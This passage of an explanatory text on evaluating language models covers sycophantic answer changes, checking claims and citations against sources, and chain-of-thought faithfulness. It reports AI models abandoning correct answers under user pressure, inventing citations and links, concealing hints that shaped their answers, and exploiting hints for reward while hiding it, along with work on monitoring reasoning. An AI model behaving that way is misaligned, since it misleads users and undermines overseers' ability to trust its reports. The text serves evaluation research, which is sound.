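or a probability of 44 percent. The chatbot should now doubt its answer, even though the user has given no reason. If it had been 99 percent sure, the same objection would leave it 95 percent sure, and it should hold its position. Atwell and co-authors (2025) score models against a standard of this kind, a Bayesian account of consistent updating.

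In a typical test, the evaluator disputes right and wrong answers alike, so an objection carries no information about whether the answer is correct. The model has no access to this fact, so a single change by an uncertain model is weak evidence of sycophancy. Repeated changes are harder to justify, because the ninth "You are wrong" from the same user adds almost no evidence to the first.

Deference occurs when a model gives in even though it could work out the right answer. Huang and Zhang tested for this with arithmetic problems in which a model tracks a counter over several rounds and decides whether it has passed a threshold. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. Under four of the six politely worded challenges, the share of its replies with visible working rose from 15 percent to between 70 and 91 percent, and most of those replies reached the correct answer.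 Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly skipped the calculation. When the user stated an opposing opinion and Haiku wrote no working, it switched sides 98 percent of the time. Both models ran without extended reasoning, which many users now have switched on and which might have helped Haiku.

Tang and colleagues found signs of deference in models' written reasoning. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and maintained this until it collapsed on turn 12. Its reasoning for that turn called agreement a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained none. In the collapses they analysed on false-assumption questions, the correct fact appeared in the reasoning 83 percent of the time for DeepSeek and Gemini each, and 50 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet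 5. This is good evidence that the fact was still available to the model in those cases, although written reasoning does not always reveal what produced an answer.

The remaining possibility is that the model has lost the fact. An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so any loss ends with the conversation and can be tested by asking again in a new one. Llama 3.2 3B answered 89 percent of its collapsed questions correctly in a new conversation, so in most cases the pressure had made the fact harder to produce without erasing it. If the model fails in the new conversation too, its first correct answer may have been a guess, or the new wording may not prompt the fact well.

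### When the user is right

A model that never changed its answer would pass every test of collapse, but it would also keep all its errors. With p and q both at zero, a model that started at 80 percent accuracy would stay there. If a chatbot recommends two dorvanol tablets and a pharmacist points out that the safe dose is one, the chatbot should change its answer.

Dutta and colleagues show that a remedy for collapse can easily cause this failure. When a model reversed its answer, their system asked the same model the question again in two new conversations, worded differently, and used the result if the two agreed. Otherwise it gave no answer. In tests with two small models, this rule reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. On a separate set of 200 cases in which the user's correction was genuine, correct final answers fell from 163 to none, because the new conversations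 left out the user's evidence as well as the pressure.

An evaluator can detect such stubbornness by including valid corrections. Two existing benchmarks, DuET-PD (2025) and SycoBench-600 (2026), do this by testing models with both misleading and correct suggestions. The true and false corrections should sound alike, so that the model can't tell them apart by tone. Here are some invented results for three models:

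| Model | Right answers abandoned after a false correction | Wrong answers fixed after a true correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Checks the claim | 10% | 80% | 70 points |

A model that never accepts a correction would score best on a test with only false corrections, and a model that always accepts them would score best on a test with only true ones. Subtracting the rate at which a model accepts false corrections from the rate at which it accepts true ones gives zero for both models, because neither responds to whether the correction is true.

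Huang and Zhang calculated a similar difference for the arithmetic problems, where the user stated an opinion instead of supplying a worked correction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51.1 points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, abandoning right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A single rate of changed answers would not have distinguished Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's abandonment of right answers.

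Evaluators can also vary the evidence in the prompt. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested a version of Claude Sonnet on debatable questions, such as whether the United States should continue fracking. When the model reasoned step by step, the framing of a question had almost no effect on its answers. Its agreement with a claim rose when the prompt included evidence for it and fell when the prompt included evidence against it.

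## Checking an answer against its sources

A model that consistently repeats a falsehood can pass tests that only compare its answers with each other, but checking an answer against an outside text can expose the error. This check measures faithfulness to a source when the user has supplied the text. Researchers often call the result factuality when the text is an encyclopedia or the web, although it still only shows whether the answer agrees with those pages.

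An evaluator usually splits the output into single claims, finds the passage that should support each one, decides whether it does, and reports the share of claims that are supported. Suppose a chatbot summarises a correct dorvanol leaflet in ten claims, and eight of them match it. The ninth is that the tablets should be kept in the fridge, which the leaflet doesn't mention, and the tenth gives twice the leaflet's dose. The summary scores 0.8. A summary with the right dose and two harmless inventions about storage would get the same score.

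The share of supported claims also depends on how the answer is written and divided into claims. "Two tablets every eight hours" and "six tablets a day" count as two unsupported claims but come from one mistake. Adding ten trivial claims that the leaflet supports would raise the share from 0.8 to 0.9 without correcting the dose. An evaluator should therefore list the failed claims as well as reporting the share, and can decide beforehand that some errors, such as a wrong dose, fail the whole answer.

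### Deciding whether a passage supports a claim

QAGS, which Alex Wang, Kyunghyun Cho and Mike Lewis proposed in 2020, checks a summary against its source. A program generates questions from the summary, answers each one from the summary and again from the source, and compares the two answers. If a leaflet says an adult can take one tablet every eight hours and a chatbot's summary of it says two, the answers to a question about the dose would differ.

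The method checks only the claims covered by the questions the program generates. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) tried a similar check in *FActScore*. It worked less well than asking a model whether each claim was true, because they had little control over the generated questions.

Entailment classifiers need no questions, but many were trained on pairs of short texts and perform poorly on whole documents. SummaC (Laban and co-authors, 2022) therefore scores each summary sentence against every source sentence, keeps the best score for each summary sentence and, in its simplest version, averages those scores. This can miss support that is spread across several source sentences. If the leaflet gives the tablet strength in one sentence and the limit of three tablets a day in another, neither sentence alone entails "no more than 600 mg a day".

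*MiniCheck* (2024) presents a small classifier trained on pairs of similar documents, only one of which supports a given claim. For each fact in the claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined. It then wrote a document that included all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence of a pair produced a similar document that no longer supported the claim. The classifier had to combine sentences to tell the two documents apart.

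Real summaries can be just as hard to check, because a single sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. In one example, a model wrote that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the original interview agreed with the airlines about weather and disagreed only about labour.

*MiniCheck* compares checkers on ten datasets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. The measure is balanced accuracy,

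½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

where TP and FN are the supported claims that the checker accepts and rejects, and TN and FP are the unsupported claims that it rejects and accepts. A checker that accepts everything scores 50 percent, however many of the claims are supported.

| Checker | How it decides | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | Questions, like QAGS | 66.5% |
| SummaC, simplest version | Entailment between sentences | 67.9% |
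| MiniCheck, largest version | Entailment, trained on the synthetic documents | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | Prompted as a judge | 75.3% |

The small classifier nearly matched GPT-4 on average, and running it on the full test set of 13,000 claims cost $0.24 instead of $107. But scores varied widely by subject. GPT-4 scored 87.8 percent on one dataset but 59.2 percent on ExpertQA, where experts had written the questions and no checker exceeded 60 percent. Today's models would probably do better, but evaluators still can't assume a checker that works on news summaries will work on specialist advice.

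Splitting claims further did not consistently make the verdicts more accurate. Breaking each sentence into its separate facts, usually two to four, raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, at two to four times the cost. Splitting is still useful for finding which part of a sentence failed.

Separating a claim from the rest of an answer can also remove context. "It should not exceed 600 mg" means little without the sentence before it. When GPT-4 rewrote such claims to make sense alone, between 11 and 57 percent of them changed, depending on the dataset, but accuracy did not improve. The checkers already had the right document and could apparently infer what "it" meant. A checker that must first search for a document lacks this help, so *MiniCheck* still recommends rewriting claims in that case.

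### Biographies, Wikipedia and the web

Models often answer without a supplied document. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check every claim against Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies it wrote, with refusals excluded. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and Perplexity, which had a search engine, 71.5 percent. Forty percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so a single verdict per sentence would have been too coarse.

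These systems are very old, but two of the patterns matter for anyone who checks only part of an answer. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure, which fits Kalai and colleagues' theory about facts that seldom appear in training data. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the start, so someone who checked only the first few sentences would overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

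Annotating one biography cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also automated the process. Their program retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and prompts a language model to judge whether the claim is true. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's biographies without the passages, it scored them at 82.1 percent, nearly twice the annotators' figure. With the passages in its prompt, it scored them at 47.6 percent.

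A total can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong, because accepting five false claims and rejecting five true ones leaves the score unchanged. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller Llama model did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The Llama model, combined with a second method, came closer to the annotators' totals for two of the three systems because its mistakes tended to cancel out. ChatGPT would have been the better choice for finding an individual error, such as a wrong dose.

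FActScore also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores in a later comparison, although GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims and ChatGPT's averaged 37. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals along with the score.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates its three assumptions: whether a claim is supported is beyond dispute, all claims are equally important, and the facts in the knowledge source neither conflict nor overlap. Wikipedia biographies come fairly close to meeting the first and third, but the open web does not, which is a problem for methods that replace Wikipedia with a search engine.

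The best known of these checkers is SAFE, which Jerry Wei and co-authors published in 2024. A language model splits the response into individual claims, rewrites each to make sense alone, discards irrelevant ones, and runs several Google searches on each remaining claim before judging it. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76, so a disagreement with human annotators is not always the checker's error.

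Wei and co-authors also proposed a score that penalises short answers. If S claims have support and N do not, precision P is S/(S + N). Recall R is S/K, up to a maximum of 1, where K is the number of supported claims a user would want. The score is

F₁@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 16, the dorvanol summary has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, and scores 0.62. A summary with only two claims, both supported, has perfect precision but scores 0.22. With K = 2, the short summary would score higher, 1.00 to 0.89, so evaluators need to choose K for the task before they see the results. The formula still gives the dose the same weight as each of the other nine claims.

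### FACTS Grounding and its judges

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses a stricter rule. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, collected 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and instructed models to answer only from the document. Model judges fail the whole response if a single claim lacks support, so the dorvanol summary would get 0 instead of 0.8. They also disqualify evasive responses, even ones the document supports, such as replying only that a company faced challenges when the user asked for the main reasons its revenue fell.

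Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, repeated the test with newer judges and added others, including one in which models answer factual questions from memory:

| Model | Answering from a document | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
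| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

A model that answers more questions correctly from memory does not necessarily stay closer to a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash from memory but no higher with a document, and o3 slightly beat GPT-5 from memory but scored about half as much with a document. These figures date from December 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. The figures are also not comparable with the benchmark's first results, which came from different judges. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports one of those first results, 83.6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early leader.

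How much to trust these scores depends on the judges. Cheng and colleagues compared their two judges with human labels on 320 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the labels 76 percent of the time and GPT-5 72 percent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the human labels counted 79 percent of the responses as supported, and a judge that passed everything would therefore have agreed more often than either. The published precision and recall imply these errors:

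| Judge | Unsupported responses passed | Supported responses failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 (51%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 (32%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

Both judges missed many unsupported responses, yet overall they were stricter than the human labels. On average, they passed 70 percent of the responses. A leaderboard score of 70 percent therefore doesn't mean that 30 percent of a model's responses contained an unsupported claim. The ranking is also less certain than the margins of error suggest. Model judges tend to favour their own outputs, and these judges come from Google and OpenAI, whose models take the top four places. Using two judges reduces that bias but may not remove it.

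The judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In the tests by Jacovi and colleagues, GPT-4o passed 32 percent of unsupported responses with one prompt and 98 percent with another. The second prompt had the higher overall accuracy (83.7 percent against 80.5) because most of the test responses were supported, and GPT-4o passed nearly all of those with it. An evaluator who chose the prompt by accuracy would have picked the one that missed almost every unsupported response.

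### Three counts for citations

An audit of an answer's citations has to check whether each cited work exists, whether it contains what the answer attributes to it, and whether every claim that needs a citation has one. Suppose an answer makes ten claims that need citations and cites one page each for eight of them. Two of those pages don't exist, and three exist but don't support the claim. Coverage is then 80 percent, 75 percent of the cited pages exist, and half of the existing pages support their claims. A program that only tested whether the links opened would report 75 percent, although only three of the ten claims have a citation that supports them.

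A sentence with a citation may be no more likely to be supported than one without. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0 percent of the supported sentences and 37.6 percent of the unsupported ones in biographies written by Perplexity. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news.

### News answers in 14 languages

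The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger audit and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and opinions the assistant had added. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers.

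| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Accuracy varied much less than sourcing did. Each assistant had significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 percent of its answers, so those with better sourcing were not noticeably more accurate.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers. In 54 percent, it made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as crediting a broadcaster without linking to it, compared with at most 4 percent for any other assistant. The test may have encouraged such claims, because each question began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have complied only superficially, and ordinary users, who rarely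 give that instruction, might see such claims less often.

Copilot and ChatGPT, like Gemini, sometimes invented plausible links to pages that did not exist. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT as sources for an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but used only three. One of the six unused pages was about a 2012 mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

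Quotations need a separate word-for-word comparison with the source, because an entailment classifier could easily pass a misquote whose meaning is much the same as the original. Of 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12 percent had significant problems with those quotes. In an answer about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

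The BBC had run a similar test on its own content a few months earlier. In that round, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to the broadcaster DW. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC-rated answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the share with an accuracy issue fell from 31 to 25 percent. The comparison is rough because the rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers, respectively, and the first used paid versions of some assistants.

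The raters also worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, and those organisations want more control over how it is used. This conflict of interest matters more when raters judge context than when they note a missing link. The assistants have changed since 2025, but no newer round seems to have replaced these results. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still relies on the 2025 figures. It also reports that 10 percent of people in a Reuters Institute survey now use chatbots for news.

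### When the source is wrong, old or silent

A source can be out of date as well as misprinted. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. A checker that compared only the claim and the article could find the claim fully supported, so an evaluator also has to compare dates for anything that changes over time.

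FACTS Grounding excludes such errors from its score by design. Its instructions forbid models from using outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document, so a model that silently corrected the misprinted dorvanol leaflet would fail. This is a reasonable way to measure faithfulness, but a hospital choosing a chatbot would also need to verify the leaflets.

A checker can also mark a true claim as unsupported because the evidence is in a source they did not consult. An annotator for Min and colleagues rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because Arbore's Wikipedia page does not mention the job, although the newspaper's page does. When the researchers re-examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that had been marked unsupported, they found that 10 percent were annotation errors, typically of this kind.

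Assistants make the opposite mistake when they treat missing evidence as evidence that a claim is false. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by recording "contradicted" and "not found" as separate verdicts, which *MiniCheck* and many other checkers merge into "unsupported". In the dorvanol summary, the leaflet contradicts the dose but doesn't mention the fridge, so the dose needs correcting and the claim about the fridge needs another source.

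## Checking whether the stated reasoning supports the answer

When a model explains its answer, a reader can ask whether the reasons justify the answer and whether they produced it. A well-written explanation makes it easy to assume both. For example, a chatbot recommended two dorvanol tablets "because adults clear the drug quickly" after the user mentioned their brother's opinion. If it would have recommended one tablet without that remark, its stated reason did not produce the answer. The reason doesn't justify the answer either, because a drug that clears quickly can still be dangerous at twice the safe dose.

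An explanation can be correct without having influenced the model's answer. For example, a model that has memorised the answer to a sum can write out a flawless calculation that it didn't use. A model may also depend on every step it writes and still get one of them wrong.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Many commercial products show only a summary of it, so an outside evaluator may be testing the summary.

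### Planting a hint

An evaluator can investigate what produced an answer by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and co-authors did this in 2023 with biased prompts, some of which included an answer from a supposed expert. The bias changed the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention it.

Chen and co-authors at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. The evaluator first asks a multiple-choice question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the evaluator checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The score is

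acknowledged switches / all switches to the hinted option

One test measures how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

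Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. They included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the option before, and an answer key obtained without authorisation. Hints written as text changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged reliance on the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate was 79.4 percent for the unauthorised answer key, 53.9 percent for the professor's opinion and 35.5 percent for the claim about an earlier choice.

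The last figure may be too low. Only about 11 percent of answers changed when that hint was added, and some of those might have changed anyway. In such cases, the test would count the reasoning as unfaithful for omitting a hint that had no effect.

The scores also depend heavily on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compared Claude's verdicts with those of a more lenient method. That method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and sent the rest to three model judges.

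| Model | Phrases, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the lenient method and seventh by Claude's verdicts. The two methods disagreed most on the hint that gave a professor's opinion, with overall rates of 97.3 percent by the lenient method and 53.9 percent by Claude's verdicts. Reasoning can mention the professor's opinion and then present an independent argument for the same option. A reader would still know that the hint was there, so the lenient standard may be enough for someone who only wants a warning. Young's hints were also more explicit than those of Chen and co-authors, which may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1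 scored so much higher than 39 percent.

An explanation can leave out a hint without giving false reasons. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short explanation must omit much of the computation behind an answer. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. This is a fair objection to calling all such explanations false, but the person asking about dorvanol would still need to know that the brother's remark influenced the answer.

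Users may miss a model's acknowledgement of a hint if it appears only in the reasoning text. By a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a final answer may leave out the hint because it leaves out most of the reasoning.

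### Cutting short or corrupting the reasoning

Another way to test whether the reasoning matters is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. In a separate test, they replaced one sentence with an incorrect version and let the model continue from there.

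In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 percent to 20 percent in its written steps, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. The written steps had clearly influenced its answer.

For each task, the researchers calculated a score, roughly the average share of answers that differed from the original across all the places where they made the change. A score near zero means the reasoning hardly affected the answer.

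| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model gave nearly the same answers to the easy science questions whatever its reasoning contained. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so the fact that reasoning affects an answer doesn't show that the reasoning is good.

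Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy. So the benefit of reasoning did not come just from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against information being encoded in the particular wording. The model dates from 2023, but researchers still use these tests.

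If a planted mistake leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have used the written reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake. If the answer changes, the reasoning influenced it, but something the reasoning doesn't mention may have shaped what the model wrote. For example, the brother's remark could lead a model to write that adults need 400 mg, and that sentence could then lead to the two-tablet answer. The reasoning would pass the corruption test without mentioning the brother.

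More recent work finds that how much the reasoning matters depends on how difficult the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at different points in their reasoning and made them answer. They also trained classifiers to predict the final answer from the models' internal activations, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the text so far indicated an answer. On general knowledge questions, the forced answers and the classifiers' predictions usually matched the final answer from early on, well before Gemini could identify it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's forced answers improved at about the same rate as Gemini's predictions. The difference between the two sets of questions was smaller for GPT-OSS.

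Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions performative. That may be too harsh, because a model can reasonably check an answer it already favours. But much of the text was unnecessary, since stopping once the classifier was confident cut up to 80 percent of the tokens on general knowledge questions and 30 percent on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

The later steps in a long explanation may affect the answer least. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which corrupting a step stopped affecting the answer about 70 to 85 percent of the way through the explanation. It also cites evidence that rewarding only correct answers in reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

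### Plausible reasons for contradictory answers

Explanations can be unfaithful even when nobody plants a hint or edits the text. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of questions in which exactly one answer should be yes. For instance, they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and separately whether the salt flat is south of the river.

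When asked whether India is south of Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In an example response, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. But it also answered no to the reversed question in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing in an example response that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might persuade someone who saw only one of them.

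The researchers sampled ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair if the model's accuracy on its two versions differed by at least 50 points and the errors followed a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5 percent of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.4 percent. Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance.

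Allowing Claude more tokens for reasoning slightly raised its rate. With 1,024 tokens, it failed at least once to commit to an answer on 27 percent of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that fell to 6.5 percent, and it sometimes made up reasons for a yes or no.

One alternative explanation is that changing the order of the names changes which facts a model recalls. In the typical model, about half of the flagged pairs differed only in the facts given, such as two release dates for the same film, so recall may explain some of those. In another 18 percent, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which recall can't explain. Ambiguous questions are also a problem, and before the researchers improved their filter for them, the rates ranged from 3.2 to 19.6 percent.

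### When a model needs to write the steps

Written reasoning may still be useful for monitoring a model, even though the evidence so far might suggest otherwise. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the usual hints are too easy, because a model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down. If the model has to work something out to use a hint, the steps are more likely to appear in its reasoning.

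METR gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. One clue, in a fake record of a software change, gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The problems had whole-number answers instead of multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was unlikely. METR also measured how well each model could use each clue without writing out its reasoning.

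In 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not use without reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have hidden what it was doing. But METR counted reasoning as faithful if the model mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. A model that said the sum 7 + 8 × 2 came from a dream and then calculated 23 would pass. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

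METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and a model's reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the others. It did almost as well with simple clues, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a valid derivation.

The models often ignored the clues at first, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them comply, which may also have made them more open about using the clues. But Dhoot reports a similar pattern across 11 models in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. Those models followed simple hints without saying so at well above the baseline rate, but they did this with hints that required computation only at about the baseline rate.

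This is good evidence that written reasoning can reveal complicated behaviour. It is less reassuring about sycophancy, because a model can follow a hint like "my brother thinks it's two tablets" without working anything out.

Evaluators can also ask whether an explanation helps to predict the model's other answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has a second model predict how the first will answer similar questions, with and without its explanation, and calculates

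gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If the chatbot recommends two tablets because adults clear dorvanol quickly, it should still recommend two when the user doesn't mention a brother. If it recommends one tablet instead, the explanation has led to a wrong prediction. The paper finds that explanations help on average, though some can still be misleading.

Developers have no common standard for reporting such tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of them. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness in different ways, and Google DeepMind does not report it systematically in its safety framework reports.

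### Grading the steps of a proof

Even reasoning that produced the answer may fail to justify it. This is easiest to test in mathematics, because experts largely agree on what counts as a valid step. A correct final answer doesn't show that the steps were valid. For example, someone can "simplify" 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and get 1/4, which is correct, but the same method fails for almost any other fraction.

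For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, and expert graders marked the full solutions. No model scored above 30 percent and most scored below 5 percent, although leading models already matched top human competitors in contests that mark only a final number. Current models are far better at writing proofs, so these scores are out of date, but they show how much a test of final answers can miss.

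*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) describes *IneqMath*, a benchmark of problems about inequalities that checks both the final answer and the reasoning. One model judge checks the answer, and four others each look for a common type of flaw in the steps. A solution counts towards overall accuracy only if it passes all five. This is much stricter than averaging over steps. If each step in a 20-step proof has a 98 percent chance of being valid, independently of the others, the whole proof has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, chance of being valid.

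Arcuschin and colleagues looked for invalid steps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition. One problem asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c such that

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered n = 1 only. But to rule out larger n, it tried one set of numbers with n = 2, found that they didn't work, and cited a "careful examination of the constraints" that it had not written out.

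A proof has to cover every case. Suppose n is at least 3. The equation makes 3bⁿ even, so b is even. Then 2aⁿ is divisible by 4, so a is even, and 4cⁿ is divisible by 8, so c is even. Halving all three numbers gives a smaller solution, and this can't repeat forever with positive integers, so there is no solution. A similar argument using divisibility by 3 rules out n = 2. Claude's solution reached the same conclusion without any of these steps.

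In a new conversation, Claude classified its own step as invalid, and DeepSeek-R1 likewise classified its own shortcuts as invalid. So models can sometimes recognize a bad step when they reread it, even if they didn't flag it while writing. But a model judge also reads prose, so confident phrasing may keep it from noticing a gap, just as it may with a person.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof checker removes this dependence on prose. In a system such as Lean, people or models write the theorem and its proof in a programming language with exact rules. A small program then checks whether each step follows from the axioms, earlier theorems or earlier steps, however clumsy or elegant the proof is. It would reject Claude's argument because no rule allows a conclusion about every n from one failed attempt.

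The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. Lean's natural numbers include zero. If someone translating the Putnam problem uses them and forgets to require that a, b and c are positive, all three can be zero, and the equation becomes 0 = 0. A model could then give a valid proof that every positive n works, which is the wrong answer to the original problem.

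Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. A theorem that assumes n is greater than 5 and less than 3 can have any conclusion, because no number meets both conditions. Reviewers should also check for extra axioms and for placeholders that let Lean accept an unfinished proof with a warning. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but the reader must understand both the mathematics and the formal language.

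A proof checker such as Lean can't check most everyday answers. It can confirm that six 200 mg tablets contain 1,200 mg, but not that 1,200 mg of dorvanol is safe.

### Auditing reasoning without the answer

When a model reasons in ordinary prose, a second model can judge the steps without knowing the correct answer. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), the second model comes from a different family and scores the reasoning from 0 to 1 on four criteria: whether the conclusion follows, whether evidence supports the claims, whether the reasoning considers alternatives, and whether it confuses correlation with causation. The second model then points out problems, and the first model tries again.

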